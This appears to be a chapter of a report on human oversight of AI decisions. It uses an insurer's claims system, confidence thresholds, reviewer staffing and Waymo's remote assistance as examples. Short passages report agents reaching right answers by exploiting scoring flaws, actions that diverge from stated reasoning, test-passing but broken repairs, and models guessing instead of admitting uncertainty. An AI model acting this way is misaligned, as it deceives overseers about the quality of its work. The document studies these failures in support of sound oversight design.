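
Fable 5.2 had the most right answers, but it guessed on more than half of the questions it could not get right. Argon answered far fewer questions correctly, but its full answers were rarely wrong. Argon's caution may matter more than Fable's higher number of right answers if nobody will check the output. If experts will check everything, Fable may save them more work. A low guessing rate does not show that a model can answer many questions correctly, since the small model LFM3-1.7B had one of the lowest rates in the test, at 8%.

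Guessing rates can change sharply when a supplier updates a model. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Some of the change since September may come from the test, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed and revised questions in October. Rates can also vary with the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed 11% of the time at high effort and 4% at medium.

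Suppliers' figures can also change. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI revised some of Astra's published results after launch. Anyone who cites a rate in a purchasing decision should record its date, the model version and the setting.

These rates do not predict how often the insurer's system will guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures factual recall, while a claims system is given the policy and the customer's documents. The insurer can run its own check by removing an essential document from some old claims and counting how often the system decides them anyway.

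### How people use a displayed confidence level

Gaube and colleagues suggest that effective oversight may require communicating uncertainty. Experiments show that an AI system's certainty can affect how sure people feel, but its effect on their decisions is less consistent.

In an experiment with about 200 participants, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) asked people to rate their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. Their confidence varied slightly with the AI's certainty, averaging about 5.9 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. It varied even less with whether the AI was right, about 5.8 against 5.7.

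People may feel surer of their answer without changing it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that when people answered questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

Earlier experiments also disagree. *First Impressions* (2026) cites one by Zhang and colleagues in which showing a model's confidence helped people match their trust to the model. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes another in which the confidence figure beside each prediction barely affected trust, while the model's overall accuracy had more influence, whether people were told it or observed it. The insurer could combine confidence and accuracy by replacing "0.80" with "claims scored like this were right 66% of the time".

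People can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's prediction of which colour had the most dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. Some saw overconfident scores, some saw underconfident ones, and others saw scores where higher confidence meant lower accuracy. Participants in every group improved steadily with experience.

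A reviewer at the insurer would find this harder, because a claim takes longer to judge than a patch of dots and the reviewer may never learn whether the decision was right. The insurer should therefore send reviewers the results of audits and customer appeals on claims they handled, along with the original confidence level.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* cites a survey in which people made more accurate final decisions when an AI was presented as more confident than it was. This may be because people often reject good advice. In a small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of answers right on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by accepting every answer.

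This is a poor reason to inflate the scores that reviewers see. Their job is to find the system's mistakes, and a higher score gives them less reason to look. If reviewers reject too many good decisions, the insurer can show them the system's record on similar claims without distorting the score.

Participants in the same experiment then saw explanations of the AI's answers. Their confidence rose, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar result from Steyvers and colleagues' experiments with 301 participants. Longer, more elaborate explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A well-written refusal letter is therefore weak evidence that the refusal is correct.

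Readers may be more careful when an AI output expresses uncertainty. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues showing that such wording helps reduce overreliance.

Citations can also make an answer look more reliable than it is. A citation to a policy clause is useful because the reviewer can check it, but the clause may not exist or may not support the decision. The reviewer should open the document, find the passage and read enough around it to catch any exceptions. This would be quicker if the system linked directly to the passage.

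How people rate their own ability can also affect how they respond to AI outputs. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. An experienced claims handler who overturns many decisions may be catching errors or may be overconfident, and the only way to tell is to compare the handler's decisions with the correct ones.

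### Unfamiliar cases and drift

A system's past accuracy is a poor guide to how it will handle cases unlike those in its training data and tests. The confidence level may not reveal the problem, because it can be high even when the system is wrong about something new. At the insurer, reviewers should be wary of a claim under a recently introduced policy, a document in an unusual format or damage of a kind the system has rarely handled. The model analyst can help by giving them a list that shows, for each type of claim, how many were tested and what share the system got right.

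Drift in the system's performance rarely shows in a single claim, so the insurer's model analyst could track four weekly measures, though each can miss something.

| Weekly measure | What a change may mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims with confidence below 0.90, normally 20% | More unfamiliar claims or incomplete documents | Errors made with high confidence |
| Accuracy in a random sample from each confidence band | The confidence levels no longer match results | A fault in a rare type of claim |
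| Share of decisions that reviewers change | More errors by the system, or a change in reviewers' habits | Errors that reviewers also miss |
| Mix of claims by type, region and document format | The system is receiving different work | A change in performance on familiar work |

The sample must be large enough to distinguish drift from chance. Suppose accuracy in the upper band fell from 96% to 92%, doubling the errors from 64 to 128 a day. A random sample of 50 claims from that band would then contain four errors on average instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of 400 would contain 32 on average instead of 16. At 96% accuracy, a sample of 400 will usually contain between 8 and 24 errors, so 32 would justify an investigation.

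The analyst should repeat the full calibration check whenever the supplier changes the model, without waiting for the weekly figures to change. Chatrath and colleagues tie each test result to a particular version of the agent, its tools and the kind of cases it handles. If any of these changes materially, they rerun the agent and treat the result as a new evaluation.

### An agent's record of actions

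An agent's steps can be faulty even when its final answer is right. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on agents that reach the right output for the wrong reasons, for example by exploiting a flaw in how their work is scored. Other studies they cite found that an agent's actions may not match its reasoning and that software repairs can pass the tests and still not work.

Even experienced users take shortcuts when they check an AI agent's work. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at the same technology company, and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. The group was too small and specialised to show how common this is, but its members were better placed than most overseers to know what a test can miss.

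The hospital audits suggest that a fuller check includes the steps an agent took to reach its verdict. To decide whether a patient's kidneys were injured after a scan, the agent had to find the patient's earlier test results, establish when the scan took place, examine the right period afterwards and apply the clinical standard. An assessor can see from the record of its actions whether it took these steps or an unsupported shortcut. Chatrath and colleagues therefore also used a stricter definition of success, which requires a correct verdict and no serious fault in the process.

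At the insurer, a reviewer checking an agent's refusal should look in the log for the documents it opened, the customer record it searched, any calculation it made and any message or payment it sent. The software that carries out these actions should produce the log, because an agent's own summary could leave something out. Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of how an AI system reached its answer. If the agent's explanation cites a flood exclusion but the log shows the agent never opened the policy, the reviewer should treat the refusal as unsupported, even at a confidence of 0.97.

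## Setting the threshold for human review

The insurer can set a threshold for its confidence scores and refer every claim that falls below it to a person. If the threshold is too low, many errors go through unread. If it is too high, reviewers spend their time on decisions that were already right and may overturn some of them.

### The READY method

Chatrath and colleagues developed a method called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) for making this choice from evidence. It measures the system and its reviewers together, in four steps:

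1. **Run the system on representative cases without human help.** The analyst records each decision, its confidence and whether it was right, then splits the cases at random into a development set and a held-out set.
2. **Choose the cheapest threshold that meets the reliability target on the development set.** If the system refers a case only after finishing it, the threshold cannot affect its decision. The analyst can therefore try every threshold on the same saved results.
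3. **Freeze the threshold.** Nobody may change it after seeing the held-out results.
4. **Test it on the held-out set.** If it fails, the organisation needs fresh cases for another attempt, because adjusting the threshold to suit the test would make the test meaningless.

The reliability of the system and reviewers together is:

**R = c·a + (1 − c)·h**

Here, c is the share of cases the system settles without review, a is its accuracy on those cases, and h is the reviewer success rate, the share of referred cases that end with the right decision.

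The cost per case is k<sub>s</sub> + (1 − c)·k<sub>r</sub>, where k<sub>s</sub> is the cost of running the system on one case, 1 − c is the share of cases referred for review, and k<sub>r</sub> is the cost of a review. If both costs are constant, the cheapest acceptable threshold refers the fewest cases. If some reviews take much longer than others, the analyst should add up the actual costs instead.

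### The calculation for the insurer

With a threshold of 0.90, the insurer's system settles 80% of claims alone and gets 96% of them right. It refers the other 20%. If reviewers get 90% of those right, the result is:

R = 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 94.8%

Errors fall from 200 a day to 104. Of these, 64 are in claims that nobody read and 40 are in claims that a reviewer decided wrongly.

The break-even reviewer success rate is the lowest h that still meets the target. Suppose the insurer wants 94% of all decisions to be right. The claims it accepts without review contribute 76.8 percentage points, so reviewers must supply the other 17.2 from the 20% of claims they review. They need a success rate of at least 86%, and the head of claims can test them against that figure.

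The improvement depends on how well the confidence score predicts errors. Suppose a rival system is also right on 90% of claims, but its confidence score is unrelated to whether it is right. The 400 claims it refers are no more likely to be wrong than the rest, so R = 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 90%. The insurer would pay for 400 reviews a day without raising its overall accuracy.

Review raises accuracy only if reviewers are right more often than the system on the cases they receive. The insurer's reviewers are right 90% of the time, compared with 66% for the system in the lower confidence band. At that rate, they would reduce accuracy in the upper band, where the system is right 96% of the time. If the insurer referred all 2,000 claims and reviewers kept the same success rate, R would be 90%, the same as if it had referred none.

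In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) used simulated reviewers to show that review can lower or raise accuracy, depending on how often the reviewers are right. They tested software that predicts whether the Columbia River will become dangerously warm for salmon. The software was right on 92.7% of days without review. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered the combined accuracy to 91.3%, while reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

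The reviewer success rate can also change with the threshold. A lower threshold leaves reviewers with only the system's least confident cases, which people may find harder too. The insurer should therefore measure h on the kinds of claim it plans to refer, using the tests in "Why reviewers miss errors and how to test them".

### Allowing for chance

A threshold can pass a test by luck, so Chatrath and colleagues compare the target with a lower confidence bound, a cautious figure below the measured result. They use a 95% bound, which would exceed the true value in no more than 5% of repeated samples.

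Suppose the insurer tests its threshold on 1,000 held-out claims. The system accepts 800 and gets 32 of them wrong, so its accuracy is 96%. The lower bound on that accuracy is about 94.7%, and using it reduces R to 93.7%, below the 94% target. With 2,000 claims and the same error rate, the bound rises to 95.1% and R to 94.1%, so the threshold passes.

That pass depends on reviewers reaching 90%. The 86% break-even rate is based on the system being exactly 96% accurate. With the lower bound from the larger test, the break-even rate rises to nearly 90%, which leaves almost no room for reviewers to do worse than expected.

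The calculation also assumes that claims are independent. A thousand claims from one storm may share a cause and policy wording, so they provide less evidence than a thousand unrelated claims. The analyst should treat such a group as a unit when calculating the bound.

### Results from the clinical audits

Chatrath and colleagues applied READY to the 16 systems and 750 hospital audit cases described in the previous section. They used 375 cases to choose each threshold and the other 375 to test it. The target was 76% reliability. No clinician reviewed the referred cases, so the 90% reviewer success rate was an assumption.

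| System | Accuracy without review | Cases referred | Estimated R | Lower bound | Break-even h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review than the almost equally accurate Sonnet 5, and it also needed better reviewers to qualify.

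GLM-5.2 had the lowest review burden and an estimated reliability just above the target, but the lower bound of that estimate was below the target. Even perfect reviewers could not have made it qualify, because they would have seen only 10.9% of cases. Gemini-3.1-Pro qualified only by referring every case for review. Its confidence took so few values that no threshold between accepting most cases and reviewing all of them met the requirement.

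A threshold that barely meets its target on the development set may miss it on new cases. Chatrath and colleagues therefore aimed five percentage points above each target. Across 496 combinations of system and target, 95% then met the target on the held-out cases, compared with 46% without the margin.

The share of cases sent to review depended heavily on the assumed reviewer success rate. Across the same combinations, it averaged 53.0% at a 90% success rate and 76.3% at 80%. At 80%, 311 of the 496 combinations sent every case to review. An organisation that overestimates its reviewers' success rate may therefore choose a threshold that is much too low.

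How systems rank also depends on the target. At the 76% target, Qwen-3.7-Plus needed 61.9% review and MiniMax-M3 only 33.9%, although they were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence ranked its answers better. Qwen's next available threshold happened to overshoot the target by a wide margin. Sonnet 5 kept its advantage over GPT-5.4 at an 80% target, needing 41.6% review compared with 59.2%. A buyer should compare systems at several targets, including the one the work requires, which for many clinical uses would be well above 76%.

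A better score for choosing which cases people review can save them a lot of work. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) tested software that classified the stages of 136 patients' treatment. To reduce errors to 5%, clinicians had to review 82% of patients if they picked patients at random, 62% if they started with the model's least confident answers, and 46% if they used a separate score based on the evidence in each case.

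### When some errors cost more

R counts every error equally, but at the insurer, refusing a valid claim for a burnt-down house does far more harm than overpaying for a broken window.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule that takes the cost of an error into account. Let q be the chance that the system's decision is right, L the loss if it is wrong and k the cost of a review. Accepting the decision has an expected cost of (1 − q)·L. Reviewing it costs k, plus (1 − h)·L for the errors that remain afterwards. In this notation, review is worthwhile when:

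**q < h − k/L**

Suppose a wrong refusal, including complaints and compensation, costs the insurer as much as 50 reviews, and a wrong payment costs as much as five. If reviewers are right 90% of the time (h = 90%), the insurer should review refusals that have less than an 88% chance of being right and payments that have less than a 70% chance. The insurer must estimate these chances from past results, because a payment with a stated confidence of 80% still needs a review if similar payments were right only 66% of the time.

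Under this rule, the insurer never sends a case for review if the system is at least as accurate as the reviewer, however large the loss. For the most costly errors, the insurer may need better reviewers as well as more reviews.

One system can need very different review thresholds when some errors cost more than others. In the river example, Yu and colleagues assumed that missing a dangerously warm day cost as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as three. If reviewers were always right, a prediction that the river was safe needed review when its chance of being wrong exceeded 1%, and a prediction of danger needed review when that chance exceeded 33%.

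Yu and colleagues also found that a method that ranks errors better can still have a higher cost. A model combining six signals ranked errors slightly better than the software's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But referral based on the six signals cost the equivalent of 0.567 reviews a day, against 0.416 for the software's confidence, partly because it sent more days to review. The insurer should compare candidate thresholds by their total cost on past claims.

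### Actions that always need approval

Some actions need a person's approval even when the system is highly confident, because nobody can reverse them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) divides agents' actions into 12 classes. Drafting a document is fully reversible, blocking a card is partly reversible, and moving funds and filing a regulatory report are irreversible.

If the insurer required approval for every irreversible action, a person would have to approve every payment, so the insurer also needs to consider how much harm a mistake would do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) classifies actions by both reversibility and impact, and warns of approval fatigue, in which people lose attention after approving many routine requests.

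Risk tiers are groups of actions that receive the same level of control. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three, in which the agent acts alone, acts and notifies the user, or waits for approval. The insurer could adapt this by using its confidence threshold in the middle tier:

| Tier | Examples at the insurer | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Low: easy to undo, little harm | Asking a customer for a missing receipt; drafting a letter | The system acts alone and keeps a log |
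| Middle: limited harm | Paying or refusing an ordinary claim | The system refers the claim if its confidence is below the threshold |
| High: serious harm that is hard to undo | Paying an exceptionally large claim; cancelling a policy; reporting a customer for suspected fraud | A person approves every action, whatever the confidence |

The example's figure of 400 referrals a day applies only if high-tier actions are rare. If they were common, the insurer would need extra reviewers for them.

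Approval can be worthwhile in the high tier even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the system, because the action goes ahead only if the system proposes it and the reviewer agrees. If the reviewer wrongly blocks a large payment, the customer waits longer but the insurer can still pay, whereas the insurer may be unable to recover the money if the reviewer wrongly approves it.

The organisation must also decide what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) recommends requiring human approval for actions such as permanently blocking a bank account. The architecture cancels or holds the action if the request times out. If an unanswered request counted as approval, such an action could go ahead whenever the reviewer was absent.

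A well-chosen list of actions that require approval need not produce many extra requests. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorted 536 software tools into five classes of reversibility and used the classes to decide when an agent needed approval. In recorded runs, this guard stopped the relevant action for approval in all 29 attacks that could be traced to a specific action. A simpler rule, based on whether a tool read or changed data, caught 18. The guard added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

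Classifying actions can still be difficult. Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings disagreed with the labels supplied with the tools for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Whether someone could undo an action also depended on whether the software had saved the earlier state and what had changed since. The insurer should test a reversal before relying on it, for example by trying to recover a mistaken payment.

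### Checking accepted cases

The insurer has to use the weekly random sample to check whether the system is still 96% accurate on claims accepted without review.

A small sample can give false reassurance. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a check of data that an AI system extracted from clinical trial documents. Experts confirmed 35 of the 40 items with the lowest confidence and all 24 items in a random sample of the rest. But even with an error rate of nearly 12%, a random sample of 24 items would contain no errors about one time in 20.

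Checking for rare but serious errors requires much larger samples. Lonkar calculates that an organisation would have to check about 2,995 independent cases and find no errors to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 0.1%. If a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n.

A system with a high average accuracy can still be inaccurate in some categories. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tested software that extracted information about patients' housing, substance use and other circumstances from clinical notes. The software agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The auditing method learned to concentrate its checks on the weak categories. The insurer could likewise concentrate its checks on the types of claim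 where its system is weak, but it would have to adjust for the extra checks when estimating its overall error rate.

These checks take time from the same people who review referrals. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated audits on three financial-crime datasets. In one, the software referred 18.7% of cases and decided the rest automatically, but auditing the automated decisions raised the total review workload to 43.1%. Too few audits delayed the evidence needed to allow automation, while too many used up the time automation was meant to save.

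Audit evidence also goes out of date. Deng proves that past audits cannot guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how quickly conditions change. The method adds an allowance for error that grows as the evidence ages, and returns cases to manual review when the evidence no longer supports automation. The insurer could set an expiry date for its threshold and require new test results to renew it.

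### Agents that change course after an intervention

READY can reuse saved results when the reviewer sees a finished decision. But intervening while an agent is working may change what the agent does afterwards, so Chatrath and colleagues require the organisation to run or simulate the whole process with the interventions included. They have not yet tested this part of the method at scale.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI critic that monitored other AI agents and intervened when it predicted failure, either by undoing the last action or by adding a warning. The critic predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but on a set of research questions, one agent's success rate fell by about 26 percentage points with the critic in place, while another's barely changed.

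The interventions rescued some tasks that would have failed but spoiled others that would have succeeded. If p is the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failures that interventions rescue and d the share of successes that they spoil, the success rate changes by p·r − (1 − p)·d. Interventions therefore raise the success rate only when **p > d/(r + d)**.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without interventions, to measure how often the agent fails, how often interventions rescue failures and how often they spoil successes. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time. Interventions rescued about 12% of its failures but spoiled 56% of its successes, so they would help only if it failed more than 82% of the time. Its failure rate was above that threshold, and interventions raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage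 points in the full test.

Suppose the insurer's agent fails on 10% of claims and interventions would fix half of those. The insurer would benefit only if the interventions spoiled fewer than 5.6% of the claims the agent would have handled correctly. Human reviewers may give better advice than the AI critic, but the insurer should run a pilot before letting them interrupt routine work. Nearly all the harm in the research-question test came from interventions in an agent's first two steps, so reviewers might do better to wait unless the agent is about to take a high-tier action.

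### Confidence or risk tiers

Referral by confidence finds cases the system is likely to get wrong, while referral by risk tier finds cases in which an error would do serious harm, so each misses some cases that the other would catch.

A confidence threshold does not catch mistakes that the system makes with high confidence. A review tier based on payment size still works when the confidence score is misleading, and staff can easily understand and audit it.

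Tiers are a less efficient way to find errors. If the insurer referred its 400 largest claims and the system was just as accurate on large claims as on small ones, reviewers who were right 90% of the time would leave overall accuracy at 90%. They would also see mostly correct decisions, which makes it harder to stay alert. Errors on small claims would go through, and together they might affect many customers.

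The type of decision sometimes predicts errors as well as confidence does. Chatrath and colleagues compared their confidence threshold with a policy that also sent every "indeterminate" verdict to review. The second policy needed slightly less review on average (48.9% of cases against 53.0%), although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The systems' indeterminate verdicts were right only 49.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for definite ones. This suggests that an organisation should use both the confidence score and what it knows about which types of decision are often wrong. The comparison did not test tiers based on harm.

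The insurer should assign each action to a tier first, then use the system's confidence to decide which middle-tier claims to refer for human review. It could set separate thresholds for payments and refusals if it has enough past cases to test both. More tiers and thresholds would fit the risks more closely, but the insurer would need evidence to support each one.

Before anyone sees the held-out results, the senior technical leader should approve the target, the tiers and the largest share of cases that reviewers can handle. If no threshold meets the target within that limit, Lonkar would treat the system as unqualified for automatic decisions. The insurer could still use it to prepare claims for people to decide, or restrict it to types of claim on which it meets the target.

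## How many reviewers are needed

At a threshold of 0.90, the insurer's system refers 400 claims in a ten-hour day, or 40 an hour. A review takes six minutes on average, so each hour's claims take 240 minutes to review, enough to occupy four people without a pause. The insurer needs more than four reviewers because claims arrive unevenly and people take breaks.

### From referrals to a rota

If several claims arrive together, some have to wait. The Erlang C formula, which A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges, estimates how many will wait and for how long. Its inputs are the number of reviewers on duty, n, and the workload, a, which is the arrival rate multiplied by the average review time. For the insurer, a = 40 claims per hour × 0.1 hours per claim = 4.

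An analyst can do the calculation in a spreadsheet. Start with B<sub>0</sub> = 1 and, for each reviewer k from 1 to n, work out:

**B<sub>k</sub> = a·B<sub>k−1</sub> / (k + a·B<sub>k−1</sub>)**

The chance that a claim has to wait is then:

**P = n·B<sub>n</sub> / (n − a·(1 − B<sub>n</sub>))**

The mean wait, counting claims that do not wait, is P times the review time, divided by n − a. With six reviewers, P is 0.285 and the mean wait is 0.285 × 6 minutes / 2, or about 0.9 minutes.

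| Reviewers on duty | Claims that wait | Mean wait | Claims that wait over ten minutes | Share of time spent reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The backlog keeps growing | – | – | 100% |
| 5 | 55% | 3.3 minutes | 10% | 80% |
| 6 | 28% | 0.9 minutes | 1% | 67% |
| 7 | 14% | 0.3 minutes | 0.1% | 57% |

A claim can wait three minutes without harm, so five reviewers would be enough if waiting time were the only concern. But if one goes home ill, the remaining four cannot keep up. Five reviewers also have only ten spare hours a day between them, compared with 20 for six. Checking a weekly sample of 400 accepted claims at the same pace would take 40 of the 50 spare hours that five reviewers have in a five-day week.

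The formula assumes that claims arrive independently and at a steady average rate. If 60 claims arrived in the busiest hour, six reviewers would have no slack, so the insurer should plan for a normal busy hour instead of the daily average. It should also time reviews that it knows were careful. If the six-minute figure came from reviewers who were already rushing, the calculation would give too few reviewers for careful work.

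If leave, breaks and training take 30% of working hours, the insurer needs nine employees to keep six on duty (6 / 0.7 ≈ 8.6, rounded up).

An allowance of 30% for breaks and absences is realistic. In a letter to a US senator, May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, described a working day from 9:45 to 18:00 with 80 minutes of breaks, or 16% of the day, including ten minutes after every 75 worked. If leave, sickness and training took another 43 of 260 working days a year, the total loss would be 30%.

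Round-the-clock cover needs far more people. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told the same senator that remote staff at Aurora, a driverless truck company, work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week. Each person therefore covers an average of 42 of the week's 168 hours, so one post needs four employees before any allowance for lost time and nearly six with the 30% allowance.

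The insurer also needs to decide whether all reviewers should share one queue. If it split the six into two teams of three, each handling half the claims, the mean wait would triple to 2.7 minutes, because one team could have a backlog while the other was idle. Separate teams may still be worth the longer wait if specialists make better decisions. A compromise is to train some reviewers to handle both kinds of claim.

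### If referrals double

Suppose a storm raises referrals to 80 an hour. Six reviewers can complete 60, so the backlog grows by 20 an hour and reaches 200 by the end of the day. To keep up, they would have to cut the average review from six minutes to four and a half.

Faster reading can make reviews less reliable even when a short queue and more completed reviews suggest success. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence from patent offices that when promotion left examiners with fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. The insurer's 90% reviewer success rate applies to six-minute reviews and may not hold if reading time is cut by 25%.

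If the higher volume became permanent, the insurer could handle it with less than double its current staff. Eleven reviewers on duty would give a mean wait of about half a minute, which is shorter than the current wait with six, because a larger group copes better when arrivals happen to cluster. To keep 11 on duty with the 30% allowance, the insurer would have to employ 16.

### Robotaxis: about 70 people for 3,000 vehicles

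Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, runs a similar referral system on a much larger scale. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one person for every 43 vehicles.

These staff answer questions from the vehicles' software rather than driving the vehicles or watching them continuously. When the software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a shared pool, which passes it to an available person certified for that type of request. They might check whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software can use or reject the answer, and the person returns to the pool, usually within seconds. Waymo also wrote in its letter to the senator that the software resolves most of its questions before anyone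 answers.

The number of vehicles per person is therefore a poor measure of workload. Staffing depends on how often vehicles send requests for help and how long each request takes to answer. Waymo forecasts requests by city, time of day and expected mileage, but keeps the figures confidential. It says that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved.

Waymo's fleet has grown since then. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported about 4,000 vehicles in October and a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) gave a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

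Waymo's latest published figure for remote assistance staff appears to be February's, about 70. At the same ratio of staff to vehicles, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 people on duty. To manage with 70, Waymo would have to cut the assistance work per vehicle by about 85%. The real number will probably fall between the two, but outsiders cannot calculate it without knowing how often vehicles request help.

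### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) described the consequences in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services in the state. Its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

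| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Traffic lights began to fail, but Waymo's vehicles had no notable trouble |
| About 3 pm | Waymo began returning vehicles to the depot because its own buildings had lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rose far above normal and replies slowed; some vehicles stood waiting at dark junctions and added to the congestion |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspended rides and began parking or recalling the remaining vehicles faster |
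| Next day | Service resumed, except where the power was still out |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the regulator defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the vehicle eventually continued by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, and emergency workers moved two vehicles by hand.

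The total overstates the effect of slow replies because, as Waymo pointed out, it includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic and erratic human drivers. The company did not publish the number of requests or the length of the delays, so outsiders cannot work out how many more staff would have prevented the problem.

Erlang C would have been a poor guide that evening because the requests were not independent. One power cut caused hundreds of vehicles to send the same query at about the same time. Sharing staff across cities helps when one city is busy and another is quiet, but a large enough surge in one city can still overwhelm the pool.

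The vehicles were following a cautious rule, since none of them took the lack of a reply as permission to proceed. In Baum and Laux's terms, the remote staff were a gate. A claim can wait an hour for review with little harm, but a car waiting at a junction blocks the road. When delay itself causes harm, an organisation therefore needs more spare capacity or a safer place for cases to wait.

Waymo later added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, to detect surges sooner. Staff can also now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives vehicles more context so that they ask fewer questions. To respond to a surge, the company can also draw on incident managers, who work around the clock, and more than 100 on-call specialists.

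The insurer could prepare for a storm in the same way. An alert at 48 referrals an hour, 20% above normal, would give the shift supervisor time to act before the reviewers reached their limit of 60. If many claims depended on the same question, such as whether a policy covers water that entered through a damaged roof, the head of claims could settle it once and send every reviewer the answer.

### Seven companies and a Senate inquiry

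In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* summarises their answers. All seven refused to say how often staff step in to help their vehicles.

Several companies called the information commercially sensitive. Waymo argued that it would show competitors how its engineering was progressing, while May Mobility said that companies count interventions differently, so comparing the figures could mislead people. A regulator could solve this second problem by setting a common definition, as California has done for stoppages.

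Markey's report argues that frequent requests would undermine the companies' claims that their vehicles are autonomous. Without the figures, neither the report nor the companies can show how frequent requests are, and outsiders cannot tell whether staffing is adequate.

The inquiry also found large differences in who does the work and how quickly they can receive information:

- **Location.** Waymo was the only company with remote assistance staff overseas. About half were in the Philippines, although a US team handled collisions and other complex events.
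- **Licences.** Waymo required staff in the Philippines to hold a local driving licence, not a US one. It said that it trained them in the road rules of the places they served.
- **Delay.** Average one-way transmission times ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's median was about 150 for US centres and 250 for those abroad.
- **Standards.** No federal standard governed staff qualifications, response times or overseas work.

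Transmission delay is a small part of the wait. Waymo put the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", including the time a person needs to understand the scene. Placing staff in the Philippines adds a tenth of a second, far less than a long queue would add. Staff location matters more for training, supervision and local knowledge than for delay.

The companies said their vehicles would reject unsafe advice, but a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information (see "Stopping, correcting and taking over from the system"). People planning rotas should not assume that the software will catch mistakes that staff make under pressure.

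An organisation that buys a service with remote overseers should ask for the figures the inquiry could not get: the number of requests in a normal hour and in the busiest hour on record, the average handling time, the slowest 1% of response times, and the number of qualified people on duty. It can then use these figures to repeat the insurer's calculation.

### Human review at frontier AI companies

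Companies that develop the most advanced AI use agents to write code and run experiments, and rely on other AI systems to monitor those agents. People read very little of this activity. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures that the companies published voluntarily.

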